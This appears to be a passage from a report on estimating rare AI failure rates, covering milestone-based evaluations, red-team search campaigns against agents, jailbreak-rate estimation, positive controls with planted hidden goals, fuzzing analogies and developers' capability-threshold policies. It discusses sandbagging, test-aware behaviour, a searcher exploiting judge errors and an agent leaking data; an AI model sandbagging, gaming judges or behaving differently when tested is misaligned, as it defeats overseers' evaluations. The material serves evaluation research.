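| Loss and method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal penalties: splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| Equal penalties: quadratic logit decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Heavier penalty for underestimates: splitting | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
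| Heavier penalty for underestimates: quadratic logit decomposition | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |

The heavier penalty is close to Wu and Hilton's loss, which penalizes an estimate 1,000 times too low about 170 times as much as one 1,000 times too high. A few very low estimates can therefore outweigh splitting's better accuracy on most tokens. A company deciding whether a model is safe to release has reason to use the heavier penalty. Equal penalties may be better for deciding which of many possible failures to investigate first, because false alarms also waste effort.

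Splitting's lead under equal penalties is also less certain than the table suggests. The reference rates come from about 4.3 billion random inputs, so a rate of 1 in a billion is estimated from only about four events. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the noisiest reference rates, splitting no longer won consistently, although it kept an advantage on the rarest of the remaining tokens. Splitting also took 408 seconds per token on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds for quadratic logit decomposition. They recommend splitting for diagnosis, not for certifying that a model is safe, and nobody has tested it on models of modern size.

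An event such as a *jailbreak*, where a user gets a model to break its safety rules, has no ready-made closeness score. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) build one from labelled examples in *SCARCE*. They run each conversation through Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies unsafe text, and score it by how closely the resulting activations resemble those of known jailbreaks. When at least 1 in 1,000 simulated users was an attacker, the estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6 percent on average. The reference rates were uncertain by about 28 percent, so this result doesn't show that the method is accurate to within 2.6 percent.

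The scoring rule that worked best on images of handwritten digits did worse on jailbreaks, so testers can't assume that a rule that works on one problem will work on another. A kind of jailbreak missing from the labelled examples could get a low score, and the algorithm would then discard the cases leading to it. Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the estimate is unlikely to be far above the true probability. But a company that claims a low rate needs protection against underestimates, which this proof doesn't provide.

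### Forty failures from four starting points

Agent tasks often have natural stages, which testers call *milestones*. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to estimate success rates on tasks that an agent never completed from start to finish. They started the agent at each milestone as if it had passed the earlier ones, then multiplied the success rates of the individual stages.

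*Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* illustrates the advantage of testing milestones separately with a task that has two milestones, each with a success rate of 1 in 20. In 100 runs of the whole task, only about five pass the first milestone and attempt the second, so testers learn little about the second. Testing each milestone 100 times takes roughly the same computation, because each test covers only part of the task, and it reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of about 9.5.

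One of the tasks, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Phuong and colleagues ran two models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, ten times from each milestone, and both models failed every time. For each model they reported an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in a single attempt.

The calculation is Bayesian. It starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible for each milestone. After ten failures, the probability density for a milestone's rate p<sub>i</sub> is

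$$f(p_i)=11\,(1-p_i)^{10}$$

which has an average of 1/12. If the four rates are independent, the average of their product is (1/12)<sup>4</sup>, or about 1 in 21,000. The reported limit is higher because it is the 97.5th percentile: if someone drew four rates from this distribution and multiplied them, the product would be below the limit 97.5 percent of the time.

A limit can also be calculated without a prior. The probability of forty failures is the product of the four values (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>10</sup>. For any given chance of completing the task, this product is highest when the four rates are equal. Setting (1 − p)<sup>40</sup> to 0.025 gives a rate of 8.8 percent per milestone, so the limit for the whole task is 0.088<sup>4</sup>, or about 1 in 16,600. Forty failed runs of the whole task would support a limit of only 8.8 percent, or about 1 in 11. The improvement from 1 in 11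 to 1 in 16,600 comes from assuming that the rates can be multiplied.

That assumption fails if a single cause affects every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an abstract example, which is made concrete here. Suppose an agent decides at the start of each run whether a task is acceptable. It accepts in 5 percent of runs and then passes all four milestones, and otherwise it refuses to do anything. Each milestone therefore has a success rate of 5 percent. Multiplying the four rates gives 1 in 160,000, but the agent actually completes the task in 1 run out of 20. It also has about a 13 percent chance of failing forty runs in a row.

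Google replaced both Gemini models long ago, so the figure of 1 in 2,700 is now useful only for illustrating the method.

### Successes that skip the milestones

Even if the steps are independent, the product of their probabilities counts only runs that pass every milestone in the prescribed order. To see how much this matters, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared milestone estimates with measured success rates on ten tasks. The agents used GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish and tested each milestone 100 times, starting from randomly chosen runs that had passed the previous milestone.

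The measured success rate fell within the estimate's confidence interval for nine of the ten tasks when a run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer in the right order. But when only the final answer counted, all ten estimates were too low, and the measured rate was above the interval for seven tasks. The agent solved a problem about volumes of freon in 91 percent of runs, compared with an estimate of 56 percent, and completed a scavenger hunt through folders in 79 percent, compared with an estimate of 39 percent. Two of the seven misses were by less than two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with 100 runs, but the largest misses could not be.

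The agents had found other ways to succeed. In one task, a step had only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier steps could still guess correctly. In another, the agent solved a problem in marathons per hour when the milestone expected kilometres per hour. Milestones suit tasks with only one plausible route, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where the agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. They are much less suited to debugging software, because an agent can often fix the errors in any order.

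These errors are dangerous for a claim of inability because they make the action look rarer than it is. The office agent might also leak customer names by quoting an old email thread, without exporting a file. The six-step chain would still give a leak rate of one in a million, however often the agent quoted the thread.

The estimates also depended on the starting state. In the hardest task, the agent had to modify a program, run it and modify it again. Only 7 of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and all seven had produced poor code. When the researchers started the second milestone from those seven runs, they estimated a success rate of 0.1 percent for the whole task. When they started it from a human-written solution, the estimate was 4.3 percent, or 43 times as high. They compared both with a measured rate of 1 percent, but that came from a single success in 100 runs, which is consistent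 with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.4 percent, so neither estimate is clearly wrong.

For milestones that the agent never passed, Phuong and colleagues sometimes had a human expert choose the agent's actions. The agent generates several possible next actions, ranked by how likely the model was to produce them, and the expert picks the first one that looks useful. Picking action number i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so even picking the top action every time halves the estimate at each step. The agent completed a simple task of repeatedly doubling a number in 96 percent of runs, but the method estimated its success rate at 0.4 percent. Højmark and colleagues point out that a correct method would weight each choice as importance sampling does.

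### What the agent keeps after a failure

The limit of 1 in 2,700 applies to one complete attempt, but an agent in use may try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the risk then depends on how much progress the agent keeps when it fails. They count each try at a single milestone as one attempt. Under *full reset*, the agent returns to the start after a failure, whereas under *full retention* it keeps every milestone it has passed.

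In the six-step example, the office agent would need an average of about 1.1 million attempts to leak the list under full reset. If the exported file and the draft reply remain after a failed attempt, and the agent can continue from where it left off, it would need an average of only 60 attempts, ten for each step.

Suppose a task has k milestones, each with success rate p, and the agent gets B attempts. Under full reset, it must succeed k times in a row. This series can end at any attempt from number k to number B, which gives B − k + 1 possible positions, and the agent has a probability of p<sup>k</sup> of succeeding throughout any one of them. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most

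$$(B-k+1)\,p^k\approx Bp^k$$

Under full retention, the k successes can occur at any of the B attempts, with failures in between. The number of ways to choose k attempts out of B is roughly B<sup>k</sup>/k! when B is much larger than k, so the chance is at most

$$\binom{B}{k}p^k\approx\frac{(Bp)^k}{k!}$$

Both sums count some outcomes more than once, so they are accurate only when the result is small. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the risk under full reset but multiplies it by about 16 under full retention.

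Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to the record from "Implement paper". They asked how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. With a rate of 8.8 percent per milestone, the full-reset formula gives 169 attempts. An exact calculation gives 185, because it accounts for the attempts used up by partial successes. Equal rates aren't quite the worst case here, so they used a computer-assisted proof to check every combination of rates consistent with the record.

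Under full retention, the same forty failures allow only 10 attempts. The chance of at least four successes is about 0.8 percent in 10 attempts and 1.2 percent in 11. The approximation (Bp)<sup>k</sup>/k! gives 2.5 percent for 10 attempts, which is too high because Bp is nearly 1.

The gap between the two cases changes with test size. The table shows how many attempts each record allows at 97.5 percent confidence, calculated with the simple formula for full reset and the exact calculation for full retention.

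| Milestones | Failures at each | Accepted risk | Attempts under full reset | Attempts under full retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1% | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 1% | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 1% | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 1% | 37,061 | 37 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.1% | 19 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 1% | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 1% | 222,455 | 31 |

In the last two rows, with ten failures at each milestone, going from three milestones to six raises the full-reset limit from 8 attempts to more than 222,000. A tester could therefore get a much higher limit by dividing a task more finely, even if the new milestones all depended on the same skill.

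For a large deployment, whether the test is practical depends on which of the two rules applies. To keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts with four milestones, testers need about 1,200 failures under full reset and about 16 million under full retention. Testing whole runs would take about 37 billion runs for a million independent uses. Many real tasks fall between full reset and full retention. For example, if an agent saves its progress only after the second of four milestones, the risk grows with the square of the number of attempts. An agent that keeps files, notes or access to other computers after a failure is closer to full retention, and testers who assume full reset will greatly underestimate its risk.

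### Prepared states and reached states

All these limits depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the *transport assumption*, which says that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in use, whatever has happened before, is no higher than its chance from the prepared starting state. It isn't enough for this to hold on average, as the agent that accepts 5 percent of tasks shows. The assumption also fails if the agent learns from earlier attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the milestone tests don't check it. The model also requires that there be no other route to the goal, and this often wasn't the case in Højmark and colleagues' tasks.

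An agent's chance of success can depend heavily on what it has already done. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly restarted a coding agent from points in its own failed runs, using tasks it had solved in two to six of eight tries. In all 47 failed runs, the agent reached a point from which its chance of success stayed below 15 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Starting the agent from a prepared state that resembled one of these points would make it look far less capable than starting it from a state in one of its better runs.

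Testers can avoid prepared states by restarting the agent from states it has reached itself, as in ordinary splitting. But testers can't always restore a state the agent has reached. Shen and colleagues could exactly reconstruct only 70 of the 94 runs they tried, because the others printed values that changed each time. The agent may also fail to reach the states testers need. In "Implement paper", neither model passed the first milestone in any of its ten runs, so testers had no reached states from which to test the later milestones.

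## What does a failed search for the behaviour show?

Plain repetition, importance sampling and splitting all measure how often an event occurs. In an *adversarial search*, testers look for the inputs on which the event is most likely, using the result of each attempt to choose the next input. In the earlier example, where one message in 1,000 makes the office agent leak data half the time, testing with randomly drawn messages estimates only the average leak rate. A successful search would find one of those messages, but it wouldn't show how common they are.

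One confirmed find proves that the event is possible. A failed search is harder to interpret, because the testers may have looked in the wrong places. Let q be the probability that the search would have found the event if it were possible. If people check every find, so that there are no false positives, a failed search multiplies the odds that the event is possible by 1 − q. The table assumes even odds before the search.

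| Chance that the search would have found the event (q) | Probability that the event is possible after one failed search | After five independent failed searches |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 33% | 3% |
| 10% | 47% | 37% |
| 1% | 49.7% | 48.7% |

The number of attempts matters only because it can raise q. "Possible" also needs a specific meaning here, for instance that some message makes the agent leak in at least one run out of ten. If it meant only a nonzero chance, which a language model assigns to any text, q would be close to zero for every search.

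### Finding failures that random tests miss

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato and colleagues, 2018) showed early on that a learned search can find rare failures of trained agents far faster than random testing. The agents had learned by trial and error to drive a simulated car or control a simulated humanoid body. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide examples, so the researchers used records of weaker versions, which had failed more often during training. They trained a neural network on these records to predict which starting conditions lead to failure, then tested the finished agents on the conditions with the highest predicted risk.

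The median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell from 1,000 to 5 for driving and from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid. Random testing found no failures in 36 of the 50 agents, and it sometimes missed failures even when it used as much computation as training had. The method assumes that a finished agent fails in ways related to how its weaker versions failed. If further training removes the old failures and creates a new one, the predictor will pick the wrong starting conditions and q will be low.

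*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trained a searcher to test language-model agents. It tested a flight-booking assistant that had to follow 20 rules, such as quoting prices only in US dollars and asking for confirmation before making a booking. The searcher was a model about an eighth the size of the assistant's model, and it played a customer who could see only the assistant's replies. Training rewarded the searcher when checking software found a violation in the full record of the conversation. Exposing the same violation a second time in a conversation earned half the reward, and later repeats earned nothing.

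In 50 conversations, randomly chosen customer scenarios exposed violations of only 1 of the 20 rules. An untrained model the same size as the assistant's exposed violations of 7, and the best trained searchers exposed violations of 12, or 11 after stricter scoring. An operator who had used only the random scenarios would have seen no violations of the other 19 rules, even though the assistant could break at least 10 of them.

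The stricter scoring was necessary because one searcher had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The judge for four of the rules was a language model, which agreed with human labels in only 39.6 percent of 208 cases. During one training run, supposed violations of the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302, but a program that checked the records confirmed none of them. A search favours whatever the judge flags, including its errors, so a flagged case is proof of a violation only after someone has confirmed it.

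Finding no violations of the remaining nine rules is weak evidence that the assistant follows them, because it seldom got far enough to break them. In tests with one of the searchers, it called its flight search 461 times and its booking function three times, and never cancelled a booking. In one conversation, the searcher kept asking for eight seats, but the assistant never tried to book them, so the test couldn't show whether it would enforce the passenger limit. A cooperative simulated customer that just tried to complete bookings exposed a violation of the fare-disclosure rule that the trained searchers had missed.

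Searches can also find more failures than random probing when the questions are ordinary. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. Their search used earlier results to choose which kinds of reasoning to test next. Of its questions, 7.1 percent exposed a poor answer, compared with 2.9 percent for random probing. The 7.1 percent is the search's success rate, so it doesn't estimate how often the assistants fail in normal use.

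For a claim of inability, the variety of failures a search can find matters more than their number. One version of the searcher trained by Mishra and colleagues produced 1,914 flagged violations per 100 conversations, but these were violations of only 11 different rules. Another version produced 836, covering 12 rules. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in five systems. Guided search found more failures than random testing in nearly all configurations, and a guided search that also aimed for variety found fewer failures but more kinds.

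### A guaranteed lower bound

Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible outputs for a single prompt and turn their finds into a lower bound on p(x), the event's rate on that prompt. They assume that once a text has become harmful, it stays harmful however it continues. If the judge flags the first ten tokens of an output, every output that starts with those tokens is therefore an event. The branch's probability is the product of the ten token probabilities, and the probabilities of branches that don't overlap can be added:

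$$p(x)\;\ge\sum_{\text{harmful branches found}}P(\text{branch})$$

This bound has no confidence level, because the calculation uses exact probabilities instead of random samples. It can only rise as the search continues. The algorithm favours likely branches whose activations resemble those of known harmful responses. If this is a poor guide to harmful branches, the search will find fewer of them, but the bound will still be valid.

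Nazeri and colleagues compared the method with plain sampling, allowing each 1,000 generated tokens per test. The table shows their results at temperature 1, with each token sampled from the model's ten most likely.

| Model and topic of the request | Guaranteed lower bound | Upper limit from plain sampling (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosives | 2 in 100 trillion | 26% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, explosives | 4 in 10 million | 5.2% |
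| Llama-3.2-3B, Wi-Fi hacking | 8 in 10 billion | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, bank robbery | 2 in 100 million | 10% |

Plain sampling found no harmful responses, so its lower bound was zero in every test. This isn't surprising, since the upper limits imply that the budget of 1,000 tokens allowed only about 10 to 70 responses. The comparison also favours the search, because the budget counts one token for each branch the search expands, even though scoring the possible continuations also requires running the model. But at a rate of 4 in 10 million, plain sampling would need millions of responses to find even one harmful response.

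In three of the four tests, the judge was a list of three keywords. A response about Wi-Fi hacking counted as harmful if it named one of three software packages, even if it also warned that hacking is illegal. The guarantee therefore applies to the rate at which the model uses a listed word, which may be much higher than the rate at which it gives useful help. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful responses that the model "cannot be certified for safety". The responses rule out a rate of zero for what the judge counts as harmful, but a lower bound of 4 in 10 million is consistent with a safety limit of 1 in 10,000.

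The tree doesn't give a comparable upper bound, because a harmless beginning can still lead to a harmful ending. The search can count an output as harmless only once that output is complete, so the upper bound has to include everything unexplored. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the search would have to find complete harmless outputs that together account for 99.99 percent of the probability. If each answer has a probability of 7 in 10 billion, like the 200-token answer in the earlier example, this takes about 1.4 billion answers. Nazeri and colleagues therefore take their upper bound from plain sampling and the Clopper-Pearson interval.

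### One campaign is one trial

A *campaign* is a complete search, such as a week in which an expert tries to make the office agent leak data. The expert bases each attempt on the results of earlier ones, so the attempts aren't independent draws from a fixed source, and Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. If the expert fails 100 times, the result is one clean trial, which by itself gives an upper limit of 95 percent on the chance that such a campaign succeeds. The 100 failures don't establish a leak rate below 3 percent. A second trial requires a new campaign with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework in their own favour by counting each attempt as a trial.

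To measure the evidence from a clean campaign, Kaur extends the likelihood ratio for passive tests. Let q<sub>1</sub> be the chance that a campaign produces the event in a system with unacceptable risk, and q<sub>0</sub> the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. The evidence from n independent clean campaigns, in bits, is

$$n\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}\right)$$

Each bit of evidence halves the odds that the system is unacceptable. If q<sub>1</sub> is 0.9 and q<sub>0</sub> is 0.1, one clean campaign provides 3.17 bits, which divides the odds by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence for a rate of 0.05 percent over one of 0.1 percent.

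If q<sub>1</sub> is 0.9 but q<sub>0</sub> is 0.85, a clean campaign provides only 0.58 bits. Five such campaigns provide 2.92 bits, less than one campaign of the first kind. Kaur chose these numbers for illustration, but a q<sub>0</sub> of 0.85 could occur if the judge often raises false alarms or if the testers define the event so broadly that nearly every system produces it. Readers therefore can't tell how much evidence a failed search provides if they know only how often the search succeeds against vulnerable systems. For a strict claim that the event is impossible, q<sub>0</sub> is zero as long as people confirm every find, and the result depends only on q<sub>1</sub>, as in the first table.

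Campaigns add less evidence if they share a blind spot. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the office agent's weakness, if it has one, is of a kind that the company's testers never look for. If it is of another kind, each campaign has a 90 percent chance of finding it. The average chance per campaign is 63 percent. Five clean, independent campaigns with that chance would reduce the odds of a weakness to 0.7 percent of their original value. With the shared blind spot, five clean campaigns reduce the odds only to 30 percent, and further campaigns by the same testers barely help.

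### Testing the search on a known case

Testers can't measure q<sub>1</sub> from a clean record. They need a *positive control*, a system known to be able to produce the event. The company could build a copy of its agent that leaks data in response to one unusual kind of request, then give it to testers who don't know what the request is. If three out of three independent campaigns find the leak, the lower 95 percent limit on q<sub>1</sub> is 37 percent, by the formula used earlier for a judge's sensitivity. If ten out of ten find it, the limit is 74 percent.

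*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a test of this kind for AI agents that investigate other models. The control was a model trained to have a hidden goal. An investigating agent identified this goal in 13 percent of runs under realistic conditions, and it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. If the agents never reported a goal that didn't exist, finding nothing would reduce a 50 percent probability of a hidden goal to about 47 percent after a single run and 37 percent after a pooled search.

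A search may work better on the control than on the real system, because a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training. Kaur adds that the measured q<sub>1</sub> will be too high if the real system behaves differently when it detects a test. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none report how often their searches succeed on those models.

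A control can also show that a search never reaches the relevant situation. If Mishra and colleagues had removed the passenger limit from their assistant, the conversation about eight seats would still have contained no violation, because the assistant never tried to make the booking. The lack of a violation is therefore almost no evidence about whether the assistant would follow the limit.

### Estimating what remains undiscovered

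Software testers also judge a search by how often it still turns up something new. In *fuzzing*, a tool runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for errors. If it has found no bugs so far, the *residual risk* is the probability that the next input reveals one. Testers can't count bugs they haven't seen, but they can record which parts of the code each input runs. If every input that reveals an undiscovered bug also adds something new to this record, the residual risk is at most the *discovery probability*, the chance that the next input adds something new to it.

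The *Good-Turing estimate* of this probability comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on German naval codes during the Second World War. If f<sub>1</sub> kinds of behaviour have each appeared exactly once in n runs, the estimate is

$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Behaviours seen only once are rare, so counting them helps estimate the chance that the next trial will show a behaviour not seen before. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* illustrates this with 2,000 random draws from a list of three-letter codes. 802 codes appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next code would be new was 802/2,000, or 40.1 percent. In 1,000 more draws, 41.2 percent were codes that hadn't appeared in the first 2,000.

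The Good-Turing estimate can be far too high when one run does many new things. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which a program's first run reaches 23 pieces of code, so the formula gives 23, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the runs that reach at least one piece of code seen only once. On eight real programs, the median error of this method was a fifth of the Good-Turing estimate's.

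The company could sort the office agent's 600 runs by the sequence of tools the agent used. If 12 sequences appeared once each, and the runs were independent, the chance of a new sequence in the next run would be about 2 percent. This would show that the agent is still doing things its testers haven't seen, but it wouldn't improve on the 0.5 percent limit that comes from finding no leaks. The estimate also doesn't cover leaks that use a familiar sequence, since an agent that has sent hundreds of harmless emails can put customer names in the next one without using a new tool.

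All these estimates assume that the inputs come from a fixed source. Many modern fuzzers adapt by keeping the inputs that reached new code and generating variants of them. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) shows that with such fuzzers, the chance of discovering a particular error rises during the campaign, so fixed-source estimates are systematically too low. An engineer who stops when such an estimate falls to the permitted risk may have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

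For example, suppose only one random message in a million makes the office agent leak data through a calendar invitation. Once a search finds messages that make the agent open the calendar and focuses on variants of them, the chance might rise to one in a thousand per message. An estimate from the early runs wouldn't account for this increase. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) reports that the bias shrinks as discoveries slow down, and Böhme and colleagues propose estimators that allow for it. Searchers that learn from their finds, like the one in *PROBE*, also change where their inputs come from, so the same bias can affect estimates based on their results.

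### Matching what outsiders can spend

Böhme's *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that a residual-risk estimate applies to attackers whose resources and fuzzing tool are no better than the tester's. A failed search for a behaviour in an AI system has the same limit. If the company's testers spent a week on each campaign, their q describes what similar people can find in a week.

Outsiders can usually make many more attempts than the company can. If ten independent campaigns by the company all fail, the chance that another like them would succeed is at most 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But if 1,000 outsiders run similar campaigns after release, someone will almost certainly find a leak even if each campaign has only a 1 percent chance of success. The earlier rule of 58 clean trials for every use would require the company to run about 58,000 clean campaigns to cover 1,000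 outside ones.

Outsiders can also share a message that makes the agent leak data. As others copy it, the average leak rate in use will rise although the agent hasn't changed. They also don't have to start from scratch with each product. Mishra and colleagues trained their searcher on an assistant built on one model, then used it without further training on an assistant built on another, where it exposed violations of 8 of the 20 rules. The training needed only two data-centre graphics chips, which many outsiders could afford to rent.

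A developer can't match the number of outside campaigns, but it can make each of its own more powerful. It can give testers a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, let them train the model on the tested action, or give them access to its activations and the surrounding code. If these advantages made an internal campaign at least 100 times as likely as an outside one to find any given weakness, about 580 clean campaigns would be enough instead of 58,000. But the factor of 100 would have to hold for weaknesses that nobody has found, and developers can't confirm that from a clean record. They can test whether it holds for known weaknesses by giving the same positive control to their own testers and to a second group with only the access and tools that outsiders have.

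The comparison also changes over time, because outsiders gain better tools and learn from each other's results. Published work cited by Kaur indicates that later searches have overturned clean results by putting a request the model had refused into another form. A developer who wants to keep relying on a failed search must therefore repeat it as outsiders' methods improve, even if the system stays the same.

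## What do developers and regulators claim, and does the evidence support it?

Developers of the most capable models make much broader claims than the office agent's company. They state that a model can't replace their own researchers, or can't take the place of a leading specialist in designing a new biological weapon. Developers' policies set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. A developer who concludes that a model falls short of a threshold can release it without those safeguards.

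### What the policies and laws require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems in positions of trust, and one concerns AI that automates research. At each threshold, a developer "should make a strong argument" about the risk, for instance that users won't become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". The argument about sabotage may include tests showing that models "lack the ability" to carry it out irreversibly.

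The policy uses numbers to define how capable a model must be to cross a threshold. For example, a model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. But the policy gives no maximum rate, number of trials or confidence level for deciding that a model falls short. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle the question. It also admits that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

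Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that has reached a "High" threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". For biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021, according to the thresholds quoted in Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). Stein-Perlman objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse. Another objection is that the cybersecurity threshold requires a model to automate attacks, although a model might greatly help human attackers long before it can do that.

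Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, and DeepMind sets a lower alert threshold for each. If a model doesn't reach the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular round of testing won't reach the critical level. The claim of inability therefore also covers models that nobody has tested for that ability.

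*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from DeepMind, explains why such thresholds are hard to turn into tests. Testers can't directly check whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, so they might instead check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. Even if a policy required 95 percent confidence in the test result, that wouldn't give 95 percent confidence that the model is below the threshold, because how the result relates to the threshold is a matter of judgement.

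Laws also leave the choice of tests to developers. OpenAI (2026) explained in a separate document in May how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law's numerical thresholds, such as more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, only define how large a harm counts as catastrophic. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Developers who sign the EU code choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin, and agree to evaluate their models rigorously. None of the three sets a rate, a number of trials or a confidence level for concluding that a capability is absent.

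### "Cannot rule out" and the burden of proof

Without such figures, a lot depends on whether a policy requires stronger safeguards only once testers have shown that a model is dangerous, or requires them unless the developer has shown that it is not. A poor test favours release under the first rule and caution under the second. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all of 20 independent trials, which leaves an upper limit of 14 percent on its success rate. Under the first rule, the developer can release it without further safeguards. Under the second, a developer who needs to rule out a success rate of 1 percent must run more trials or add the safeguards.

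Anthropic adopted a version of the second rule in October 2024. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company stopped using prespecified evaluations and began to require "an affirmative case" that models were far enough from the thresholds. It reasoned that prespecified evaluations may miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold. But a developer who chooses the tests after seeing the model can, even unintentionally, give the most weight to those with reassuring results.

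The best-known use of the rule came in May 2025. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect that month, Anthropic publicly committed not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards that includes automatic filters and tighter security. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that its earlier models had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It concluded that it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

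No test can exclude every positive probability, so "rule out" must mean that the evidence puts the model far enough below the threshold. Anthropic's policy didn't define "far enough" in statistical terms. The decision on Opus 4 was therefore a judgement that the remaining doubt was too large, and two experts who agreed on every test result could still disagree about it.

Anthropic faced a similar question in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate entry-level AI research. This time it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. As it had promised when it launched the previous model, Anthropic also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which is close to what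 the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 separated what Anthropic promises to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The "strong argument" for safety is now among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. If it is clearly ahead of all competitors with a highly capable model, it does promise to delay development until it has such an argument. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that discusses whether its models have crossed the thresholds. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. Version 3.4 requires outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model above the research threshold, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

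OpenAI has also taken precautions before a model clearly crossed a threshold. In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" level for biology, it announced stronger safeguards, wider testing and additional security. It later took the same approach to critical cyber capabilities in models such as Astra.

A rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer still depends on how hard the testers try. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason in writing before answering. Evaluations in one domain also hadn't been designed to show a safety margin mentioned in the policy, equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic said it couldn't confidently predict such a margin with its techniques, so it had relied on observations and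 rough forecasts. It considered the resulting risks minimal.

### Negative claims in recent system cards

A *system card* is a developer's published report on a new model. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic stated that its monitoring had found no sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. It reported another kind of unwanted behaviour in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, or fewer than 100 per million.

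The claim about sandbagging is harder to interpret. To turn it into an upper limit on the rate of sandbagging, a reader would need to know how many completions were monitored and how sensitive the monitor was. If the monitor checked a million independent completions but would catch only one case of sandbagging in ten, the rate could still be as high as 30 per million even if it found none. The sensitivity could well be low, because a deliberately poor answer may look just like an honest failure.

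Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 makes several negative claims in its summary:

- The model doesn't have "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to the synthesis of novel chemical and biological weapons.
- It "remains far from substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers.
- Testers saw "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities" in cybersecurity.
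- They found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

The summary gives no trial counts or intervals for these claims, although it describes a small difference in election-related results as within the margin of error. The last two claims are also about what testers found, so their strength depends on how likely the tests were to reveal the ability or jailbreak if it existed.

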